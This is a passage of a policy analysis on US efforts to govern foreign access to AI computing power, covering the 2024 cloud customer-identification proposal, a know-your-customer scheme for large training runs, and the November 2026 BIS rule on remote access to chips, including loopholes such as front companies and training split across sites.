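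On the second set of facts, the violation occurred when the chips left for Malaysia. Keeping them in a declared data centre ever since and renting them out openly and honestly would not change that. Anyone who knowingly financed or serviced those chips could also be violating General Prohibition 10. False statements about the buyer or the destination could be crimes in any of these cases.

The chip count by Megaspeed's law firm could show whether any chips are missing, but not who controlled the company when it bought them. Establishing who had control would take evidence such as internal emails and payment approvals, which prosecutors can obtain by subpoena or search warrant but a chip seller cannot.

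## The 2024 US proposal for identity checks in the cloud

In January 2024, while Megaspeed was still buying chips, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer and to report those who trained very large AI models. The rule would not have applied to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out its own servers, but it shows in detail how bank-style checks might work in the cloud.

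### Two executive orders

Most of the proposal deals with hackers. Someone who wants to attack an American power company can rent a server from an American cloud company, attack from there, and move to another server before investigators obtain a court order. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) adds that some hackers rent through resellers abroad, who might not know their customers' identities.

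President Trump addressed this problem in Executive Order 13984, which he signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. The order, which the White House published as *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This act is the law behind most US sanctions and lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Commerce had six months to develop the rules (Edwards, 2021, *Executive Order Seeks to Prevent Use of IaaS Cloud Services*) but took three years to propose them.

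By then President Biden had added AI through Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which told Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help hackers, and to make the companies' foreign resellers check their own customers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) placed the order under the same cyber emergency, declared in 2015. The rule therefore ties its AI provisions to hacking, which makes them a poor fit for a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

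### Opening an account

Cloud companies have no uniform practice for checking new customers. In 2021, companies and other commenters on an early outline of the rule told Commerce that providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment. Under the proposal, each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposed text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

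The provider first has to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. As in banking, anyone with a 25% stake or substantial control is a beneficial owner. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under US law and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese citizen living in California would count. If the customer and its beneficial owners are all US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account.

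If the customer or an owner is foreign, the provider collects a name, an address, an email address, a phone number and the places where the customer will use the service. It also records the means and source of payment, such as a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet, and, for a company, the country of registration and the beneficial owners. It has to keep the IP addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login. Commerce left out passport and other national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

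The login records could be more useful than most of what a bank collects when it opens an account, because they suggest where the customer actually works. A Singapore company whose staff all log in from Shenzhen would be worth questioning. But a careful customer can hide its location by connecting through a computer in another country.

Before opening the account, the provider must verify these identities, with documents or by other means, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Its program must specify when to refuse a customer it cannot verify, when to allow limited use under closer monitoring, and when to close the account. The provider keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Customers must report new beneficial owners, and the provider rechecks its information from time to time.

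These procedures must also suit the risks of the provider's business. The law firm Steptoe warns in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* that Commerce could therefore find a program inadequate even if it met every specific requirement. A provider would have good reason to do more than the minimum but would not know how much more was enough.

### Resellers, exemptions and fines

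An American provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller had its own identification program, with much the same checks. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the provider learned that a reseller was not checking its customers, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

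This gives the provider a reason to ask about its resellers, a reason chip makers often lacked in the smuggling cases. But Commerce did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as US providers. A subsidiary that resold its parent's service would presumably count as a foreign reseller, but the rule might not cover one that owned a data centre abroad.

Each provider would certify every year that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also report to Commerce its number of customers, its foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and the tools it used to detect large training runs. Commerce could then assess the provider or ask for an audit. The department expected about 500 notifications and estimated that reviewing them would cost it $409,200, or roughly $800 each. That might be enough to read the forms, but hardly enough to investigate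 who owned the customers.

A provider could avoid the identity checks if Commerce approved its program for deterring abuse. The program would have to look for red flags such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat data with other providers. The exemption makes more sense for hacking than for AI, because a provider that watches for attacks can catch a hacker whose papers look genuine, while a barred developer's training run looks much like anyone else's. Exempt providers would still have to report large foreign training runs.

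The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For the $190 million chip rental in the earlier example, that could mean $380 million. A person who broke the rule wilfully could also face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Cutting off a person or a country

The proposal gave Commerce two "special measures" against hackers. It could bar providers from serving a foreign person, or set conditions on the service, if that person had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or of supplying them to people who did. It could do the same to everyone in a country where a significant number of people used or resold the services for such activity. Before choosing a measure, Commerce would have to consult other departments and consider the harm to American cloud companies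 and to legitimate businesses abroad.

These measures would be slow. Under the text of the rule, providers would have at least 180 days to comply, although under the preamble a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. In 180 days, a hacker could change servers many times and an AI developer could complete two 90-day training runs. A measure would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it.

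They would also do little about AI training, because Commerce would need evidence of activity meant to compromise computers or networks, and training a model does not qualify. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that Commerce had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that someone might misuse later.

### Reporting foreign training runs

Commerce proposed only a reporting requirement for foreign AI training. A provider would have to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a "large AI model" capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning about it if that came later. It would identify the customer and give its payment details, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates of the training and the type of chip. It would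 also describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft, and any related security breaches in the past four years.

The proposal uses the same broad definition of knowledge as the export rules, so a provider could not avoid reporting by staying ignorant. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company would have to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model. Another example covers a training run that begins below the reporting standard and later meets it.

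The proposed rule did not define how large a model must be before a provider had to report it. The Secretary of Commerce would publish technical conditions, which might include an amount of computing, and update them as the technology changed. Executive Order 14110 initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations. At that level, a provider would not have had to report a training run the size of Zhipu's GLM-5, which used about a fourteenth as much computing. The Secretary could lower the threshold without another round of public comment. This would let the rule keep up as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing, but it also meant that companies could not tell from the proposal which customers they would have to report.

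### A scheme for the largest customers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had recommended a much narrower scheme three months earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Thorough checks would apply only above a high computing threshold, which they suggested setting at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 was one of the most capable models in 2023 and cost an estimated $50 million to train. A small web shop or a university department would fall far below that threshold. Egan and Heim thought that Commerce could combine their scheme with Executive Order 13984, so that customers below the threshold got only a light check.

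For customers above the threshold, they wanted providers to do more than the minimum in the 2024 rule. The provider might identify directors and senior managers as well as owners, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would tell the government about customers who met official criteria for high risk. Those criteria might include unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, or large transfers of data to such a country.

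Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into operations. In the example of a 10^26 FLOP run, the customer reaches the threshold after about 70 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about day 45 and day 72 of a 90-day run. If the provider had not finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would end the customer's access. The provider could start its checks much earlier, because customers talk to the sales staff before renting 32,500 chips.

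A chip-hour count does not show the size of any single model. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computing in total as in the training itself, because it also runs experiments. A provider that counted everything would therefore flag some customers whose largest run was well below the threshold. This error would do little harm if it led to an identity check, but would be serious if it led to a ban.

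A developer could also split its work among several providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers compare customers using cryptographic methods that protect the rest of their data, although antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. They suggested government spot checks to catch shell companies, and hoped that FinCEN's register of company owners, which was about to open, would provide some help. FinCEN has since exempted American companies from the register, so detecting shell companies would depend more on the spot checks.

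Their strongest argument for monitoring cloud computing is that a provider can switch off rented chips at any moment, whereas BIS cannot switch off a server that has reached China or see what its owner does with it.

### What billing and usage data reveal

Egan and Heim left open how a provider could tell training from other heavy uses of AI chips. Heim and a larger group addressed this in *Governing Through the Cloud* in March 2024. They studied cloud companies' privacy policies, interviewed six providers, and concluded that providers already collect much of the data needed to identify training, because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines running.

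| What the provider records | What it can show | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card and login addresses | Who the customer appears to be | Much of it can be faked |
| Number of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer could have used | Very hard, because the provider keeps the meter |
| Electricity use and traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | Possible, but probably slows the job |
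| Activity of individual chips and their memory | How hard the chips are working, and what kind of job it is | Possible, but probably slows the job |
| Code and training data | What the customer is building | The provider normally cannot see it |

A large training run has a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate for weeks, exchanging data with one another in regular ways but sending little elsewhere. A chatbot service constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

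In a research dataset, software told apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to disguise them. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Errors matter less if the software is only used to choose which customers to question. A provider with 20 customers large enough for a frontier run would get about one wrong result and could call that customer.

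Developers also now spend much more computing power on reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. In this method, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those answers looks a lot like serving users, so a classifier built for older methods could miss part of the training, although the count of chip-hours would still be right.

A customer might start training a model at one provider and finish at another, so that neither total reaches the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends recording the rate of use as well as the total. A customer with 32,500 chips working together deserves attention even if it leaves after 30 days.

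Some chips can also produce a cryptographic proof about a job without revealing the code or data, a technique called confidential computing. A customer might use it to prove that they ran a required safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this use in ordinary commercial conditions.

### An honest start-up and a disguised buyer

Suppose a well-funded start-up in Paris wants to rent 32,500 H100s from an American provider for 90 days. Its two founders own 45% each. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would check the identities of the company and both founders, and record how they pay and where they log in. If the Secretary of Commerce had set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the provider would also report the training run to the Commerce Department within 15 days. The start-up would not need a licence or have to wait for the department to respond.

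The check would cost very little compared with the rent. The start-up might care more that a foreign government would learn when it was training, how large the run was and whether it had suffered security breaches. If a European provider had enough chips, the start-up could avoid both the check and the disclosures by renting from that provider instead.

A developer in Beijing could lawfully have rented the same chips under its own name in 2024, since BIS did not treat renting as an export. But if it wanted to hide the training run from the US government, it could ask an American acquaintance to form a Delaware company and hold all the shares on paper. The company and its apparent owner would both be US persons with genuine documents, so the identity rules would not apply unless the provider found out who really controlled the company.

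The reporting duty covers transactions on behalf of a foreign person, so in principle the provider would still have to report the run. But it would first need to know about the developer in Beijing. It might notice logins from China, or a large advance payment from a company in Hong Kong. The developer could prevent both by connecting through a computer in the United States and sending the money through the Delaware company's bank.

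A front company in Malaysia would hide a foreign developer less well than one in the United States. The cloud provider would have to verify the Malaysian company's owner, keep its login records and report the training run, and Commerce would see that an unknown Malaysian company was training a frontier model. The proposal therefore gave foreign developers a reason to pose as American. The company owners in the Texas and California smuggling cases were in the United States, so they would also have passed as US persons.

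The Beijing developer could also rent from a foreign cloud company, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. A foreign company that owned its servers and kept them abroad had no duties under the proposal, even if every chip in them was American.

### Cost, privacy and foreign competitors

The comment period ended on April 29, 2024. That day the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal.

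The coalition argued that the definition of a cloud service was so vague that it could cover ordinary online storage and blogs. Commerce had said the definition would include content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. Some earlier commenters had wanted a broad definition, including the Motion Picture Association, which had argued for including web hosting.

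The privacy objection is that Americans would have had to identify themselves too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without collecting some information about all of them. Under the preamble, providers would have collected the basic details from every applicant. The text of the rule required the full list only from foreign applicants, but it also required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. Facing large fines, many providers would probably have asked everyone for documents. The coalition compared this to needing "a license to use the Internet".

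Commerce and the coalition disagreed widely about cost. Commerce expected a check to take 20 minutes, and the coalition put the official estimate at $39 per check. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a review. That comparison probably overstates the cost of the proposed checks, because a bank's review can go well beyond the proposal's minimum. But Commerce's estimate of the total cost, $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, was too wide to be very informative, mainly because Commerce did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher count included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not resell cloud services.

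Even a $39 identity check would use up almost eight months' revenue from a customer who pays $5 a month, so a provider might stop serving such customers abroad. For a frontier training run, the provider could spend a thousand times as much on the check and it would still be a tiny share of the revenue.

The coalition also doubted that the checks would work. It quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in September 2023 that identity checks would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers and could cause friction with allies. This is a serious objection to the main purpose of the rule, since a hacker may need only one server for a day and can rent it with a stolen identity. The objection applies less to AI training, because a developer cannot keep renting 32,500 chips under new names.

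Finally, the rule would bind American companies but not their foreign competitors. Commenters warned in 2021 that customers would move abroad if Commerce could cut them off. Customers with small needs could move easily. Moving a frontier training run was harder because American companies controlled most of the chips, but Megaspeed's imports of 136,000 chips show how quickly an alternative could grow. The US would be worse off if honest foreign customers left and Commerce also lost sight of the dishonest ones.

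Supporters answered some of these objections. Many commenters in 2021 favoured keeping records across a wide range of services, and some opposed any exemptions. Microsoft itself had called for customer checks on advanced AI computing. Egan and Heim argue that costs would be low because only a few large providers and customers would be involved, and that privacy would suffer little because the providers already have the billing data. They want allied governments to adopt the same checks, as happened in banking, to protect American companies from foreign competition.

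These are good arguments for checking the largest customers, but they do not support Commerce's proposed rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* explicitly sets aside the broader checks on all foreign accounts and notes the criticism of them. Commerce could have met most of the objections by exempting small accounts, but hackers use those accounts. Because Commerce put hacking and AI into one rule, a fairly cheap check on a few AI developers faced all the complaints about a costly check on everybody else.

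### What remains of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had signed himself. A White House notice (2025) on the cyber emergency lists both orders but describes only the AI order as revoked. In March 2025, AGORA still listed the Commerce Department's rule as a proposal. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since, and it is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal.

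| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | 13984 | Order still in force |
| Special measures against hackers | 13984 | Order still in force |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | Order revoked |
| Reports of foreign training runs | 14110 | Order revoked |

Commerce could therefore still finish the rules on hackers, though it would have to rework the parts that relied on the AI order. The president could bring back the reports on foreign training with a new order under IEEPA, or Congress could do so by passing a law. BIS has since relied on its export-control powers instead, in its May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese parties and in the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

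The government would have learned little about American developers from this proposal. Under Executive Order 14110, those developers had to report their large training runs to Commerce, but cloud companies had no duty to confirm those reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended that providers also check domestic customers who train frontier models, and keep records that Commerce could compare with the developers' reports.

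The 2024 proposal would not have required a provider to report an American customer, even if the provider knew that the customer was training a model with ten times the threshold amount of computing. IEEPA would be a weak basis for extending the duty to Americans, because it concerns foreign threats. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition already doubted that the law allowed Commerce to regulate dealings between Americans, even as part of a search for foreign customers. A government that wanted cloud companies to check American developers would probably need a new law.

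## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

Since November 19, 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that serve large Chinese customers. The rule restricts the chips themselves, so whoever sells or owns them now has to find out who will use them. The 2024 proposal would have given the US government information about large foreign training runs on American clouds, but it would not have stopped them.

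### Why renting was allowed

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s lawfully and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

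For some purposes it matters a lot who has the chip. An owner can resell it or build it into a weapon, and nobody else can switch it off. But a company that only wants to train a model can download the finished model, after which it no longer needs the chips.

BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025. Under the guidance that warned foreign companies about the Entity List, a licence might also be needed when someone sells chips to a foreign cloud company that will use them to train a model for a Chinese party, when the cloud company trains such a model on chips it already has, or when an American helps with the training. In each case, the person or company had to know that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

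That last condition excluded nearly all commercial training. A developer of a general-purpose model has no reason to mention a military use and may not have one in mind. The landlord of a data centre can't know how an army will use the model a year later.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself and penalise a cloud company that rented without one. The act would not restrict anyone until BIS decided which customers, chips and amounts to cover.

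The House of Representatives passed the act by a wide margin in January 2026, but the Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service. It leaves out managed platforms, where the cloud company runs the training software and the customer supplies the data and settings. This is the gap that IAPS objected to. A cloud company could turn infrastructure as a service into a managed platform by adding a layer of software.

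A very broad definition could also give BIS power over a Chinese student's use of a chatbot, because nearly every online service runs on remote chips. A size threshold would address this better than a list of products, since no chatbot user occupies hundreds of chips for weeks.

The act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### What BIS now requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without the act. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section, § 744.24, to the export rules. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. They also need one if only the company's ultimate parent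 is based there, as in the headquarters test for chip buyers.

A volume is significant if the chips involved have a combined TPP, the measure of chip speed in US export rules, of more than 12,000,000. BIS mentions both training and running advanced models as reasons for the control. A data centre therefore has to count the chips a Chinese customer uses to answer chatbot questions as well as those it uses for training, and doesn't have to tell the two apart.

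Several other provisions matter in practice:

- **Knowledge** has the same broad meaning as elsewhere in the export rules, so a seller who ignores obvious signs of a Chinese tenant can count as knowing about it.
- **Later changes of use** also need a licence. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must apply.
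- **Foreign-made servers** are covered. Foreign goods with only a small share of American content often escape US export rules, but Morrison Foerster note that this exemption does not apply here.
- **Commercial recommender systems** are exempt. These choose which products or videos to show to users of online shops and social media.
- **Existing services** may continue for 90 days, until February 17, 2027. After that, the data centre needs a licence to keep serving its Chinese customers or will "face future export restrictions".

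The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications for remote access case by case. Its policy on purchases is stricter. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps a presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered companies that want to buy these chips outside China. So on paper, a Beijing developer has a better chance of being allowed to rent chips in Malaysia than to buy them there. This makes some sense, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks the conditions.

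The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This applies even if the buyer has no connection with China. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly.

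| Transaction | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for a Malaysian-owned data centre with only Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence |
| H100s for an American company's data centre in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but reports |
| H100s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| H100s for a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan that will rent 800 of them to a Beijing developer | No licence | Licence |
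| The same Japanese data centre, if it will rent out only 700 and has no linked sites | No licence | No licence |
| H100s for a data centre in Texas that will rent 800 of them to a Beijing developer | No licence | Apparently no licence, as nothing is exported |

### A duty to know the tenant

Suppose a locally owned Malaysian cloud company wants to buy 4,060 servers, enough for the example training run. Before the rule, the American seller had to make sure the company had no Chinese parent and would not pass the servers on. If both were true, the seller had no legal reason to care who rented the servers.

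The seller now needs a licence to send the servers to Malaysia, so BIS can examine the deal before anything leaves the United States. The seller must also ask who the tenants will be. If the Malaysian company already has a contract with a Singapore firm, the seller has to find out whether that firm's ultimate parent is in China. The Malaysian company can no longer keep its customer list private if it wants the servers.

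The duty continues after delivery. If a new tenant asks for 5,000 chips a year later, the original seller may not know about it, so the Malaysian company must check the tenant itself. Morrison Foerster point out that the control applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale. A firm that bought the chips second-hand has the same duty.

BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. This goes further than the banks' 25% ownership rule. But the licence requirement depends on where the tenant's headquarters or ultimate parent is. A data centre operator that finds a Chinese investor with a 20% stake in a tenant must therefore decide whether the investor really runs the company, a question that ownership records left open about Megaspeed.

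An operator has more information about who is using the chips than a chip seller does. It sees login addresses, speaks to the tenant's engineers and receives a payment every month, and it can end the service at once. Until November, an operator that noticed a Chinese user usually had no reason to act, but now it risks losing its supply of chips if it ignores that user.

The rule may also expose banks to liability under General Prohibition 10, which bans knowingly financing export violations. When renting chips to a Chinese customer broke no rule, a bank that processed the rent faced little risk. If an operator now needs a licence and doesn't have one, a bank that knows this could violate the prohibition by lending to the operator, and perhaps by processing the rent.

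### Where the line falls

An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's faster B200, from the Blackwell generation, has about 36,000 TPP, so the threshold is about 330 chips.

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The example run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need 43 sites of this size running for 90 days, or a single site running for more than ten years. No developer would wait that long, because its model would be obsolete by then.

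The threshold hinders smaller runs much less. A run the size of Zhipu's GLM-5, at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would take roughly nine months at one site just below the threshold. That is a long time in AI development, but not prohibitive. The developer could do this lawfully and under its own name, provided it was not on the Entity List or otherwise barred. The rule limits how many chips a Chinese customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. Recording each customer's total compute as well would catch these slow runs.

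The threshold should still affect most of the large rentals. Chinese companies reportedly rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s abroad, and they would have to spread this over nearly 900 unconnected data centres to keep all of it below the threshold. One contract between Alibaba's subsidiary and Megaspeed added the equivalent of up to 45,000 H100s, about 60 times the threshold.

How to count several customers in the same building is less clear. BIS's description refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies in the plural. If each customer has its own allowance, a data centre could rent 700 chips to each of ten Chinese developers without a licence. If they share one allowance, renting 700 chips to each of just two developers would exceed it. A shared allowance would be much harder to evade, but it would also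 catch a cloud company with hundreds of small Chinese customers, none of which could train a large model. BIS could settle this when it revises the rule after the comment period.

### Splitting a run across sites

A developer could try to rent just under 760 chips at each of 43 sites and use them all for one model. The rule partly addresses this by adding up the chips in "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, sites count as linked if a network lets them pool their resources, spread the work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one.

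This definition clearly covers a cloud company that divides a customer's job between two of its own buildings. It probably also covers 43 sites training one model, because they would share the work and each would keep a copy of the model. An operator's lawyer could argue that the tenant's software, not the operators, had linked the sites. The summary does not mention common ownership, so the sites may be covered even if they have different owners, but nobody has tested the definition in court.

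Whether such a run would work depends partly on how fast the sites can exchange data. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results every few seconds. If the model has one trillion parameters and the sites exchange two bytes for each, a site must send two terabytes. This takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and receiving the same amount takes another 27. Sites that did this after every few seconds of computation would spend nearly all their time waiting.

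Methods such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, let groups of chips exchange results less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model for a while before the groups combine their changes. In one test, eight groups communicated 500 times less than usual and produced a model that was about as good. If the 43 sites exchanged results every eight hours, they would lose about a tenth of their time to waiting. Each site would have enough memory to hold the whole model.

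The DiLoCo test used small models, though, and the method may work less well with 43 groups than with eight. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the example run. A developer with $190 million to spend would take a real risk by relying on such a method at a much larger scale, but the risk will shrink as the methods improve.

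Finding the chips may be the harder part. The developer would need 43 leases of about $4.5 million each, all starting at roughly the same time in a tight market, and would have to keep 43 sets of machines running. Fewer, larger sites would be much easier to manage, but each would need a licence.

If a developer managed all this, the operators might never notice. Each would see a Chinese customer renting a lawful number of chips and sending a large file elsewhere a few times a day. None would necessarily know about the other 42, so none would have the knowledge that the licence requirement depends on. The developer could be guilty of deliberately evading the rules, but BIS would first have to discover the scheme. To do that, it would have to compare reports from many operators, as investigators do to catch launderers who split their cash among many banks. Those reports would have to name the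 customer and cover rentals slightly below the threshold.

Linking sites for smaller runs is more worrying in the near future. Three sites would be enough to train a model the size of GLM-5 in 90 days. Three leases are not hard to arrange, and three sites can combine their results much more easily than 43 can.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The House voted to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that not everyone agreed BIS already had it. Wiley concludes in its alert that the new rule materially narrows the agency's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it.

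BIS has fairly strong legal authority over sales of new chips. Selling chips to a foreign data centre is an export, and BIS has long made licences depend on what a buyer will do with the goods. It can therefore ask whether the buyer plans to serve a Chinese developer.

BIS's case is weaker when the chips are already abroad. If a Malaysian operator bought them lawfully and signs a Chinese tenant two years later, nothing crosses a border and nobody hands over a chip. BIS treats the new tenant as a change of use, which counts as a "transfer" within the country. The 2018 act partly supports this, because it defines such transfers to include a change in an item's end use or end user. But the operator could reply that it is still the user of the chips and still uses them to sell computing time. BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014 would support that argument.

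Morrison Foerster also say that BIS's assertions in the rule about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely are contestable. Any claim that those services were already illegal is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives operators 90 days to apply for a licence to continue them.

A company that wants to challenge the rule may have to wait. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act to issue the 132-page rule without advance notice or public comment. The same act exempts export controls from most of the court review that federal regulations ordinarily face. The most likely test would be an operator fighting a BIS penalty, but few companies that depend on American chips will want to be the first.

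If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would remove most of this doubt. It could also help restrict rentals of chips inside the United States. The new control applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so a Beijing developer that rents 32,500 chips in Texas seems to need no licence. Most American cloud companies would hesitate to sign such a customer, but the rule does not clearly require them to refuse.

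### An unusual author and an early test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that someone else had written.

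The timing suggests that the White House wanted quick results. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that Commerce had halted its Megaspeed investigation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. Others drafted the text in a hurry, which may explain some of its unresolved points, and BIS officials will now have to interpret and enforce it.

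In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step. Industry has until January 19, 2027, to comment. Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for a broad set of industries and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. That would be a sensible way to comply, but an operator could also use the separation to keep several groups of Chinese customers each just below the threshold.

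Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS now threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore may share more information in response, even though it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

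Malaysian operators could lose business because of two licence requirements. They need a licence for new chips even if they have no Chinese customers, and they must apply for another to keep any large Chinese customers. Megaspeed's agreement for 96 megawatts of Malaysian capacity suggests how much one such business can be worth to a landlord. An American cloud company operating in Malaysia doesn't need the first licence, so some honest local operators will lose customers to it.

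Reuters expects the rule to hurt Chinese companies that train models in places like Malaysia and Thailand. No figures on cancelled contracts or licence applications appear to be public yet, and the 90-day period has more than two months left. A developer that already had 32,500 H100s under contract on November 19 could start a training run that day and finish it before the period ended.

The rule may also become part of trade talks. BIS issued it as President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day they were due to meet. Reuters notes that Trump often makes such moves before these meetings. BIS quickly suspended its 50% ownership rule in 2025, so some data centre owners may put off expensive changes until they see whether the new rule lasts.

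### Tenants and chips outside the rule's reach

The licence requirement for five countries would have made the smuggling schemes harder to carry out. Each of the four schemes prosecuted in the United States allegedly used companies or routes in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and most of those sales needed no licence as long as the paperwork showed an acceptable buyer. BIS would now see such orders beforehand. But it has few officers in the region to check them, and an applicant can give BIS the same false lease that fooled a seller. Smugglers may also move to a country not on the list, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it.

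The main weakness of § 744.24 is that a developer can hide behind another tenant. The rule covers indirect access, so a Beijing developer cannot lawfully avoid it by having an intermediary in Singapore sign the lease. But the operator needs a licence only if it knows about the developer or ignores signs of the developer's involvement. A careful intermediary would have a plausible business, pay from a local account and connect through a computer in Singapore. If the intermediary charged 5% of the rent, its fee for the example run would be less than $10 million.

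Resellers make this easier. An operator that rents 10,000 chips to a reseller must now ask who the final users are, and the reseller may refuse to say because the operator could steal its customers. The operator could instead require the reseller to promise that no Chinese company will use more than a fixed number of chips. BIS could then blame the reseller if the promise were false, but someone would have to check the reseller's accounts to find out.

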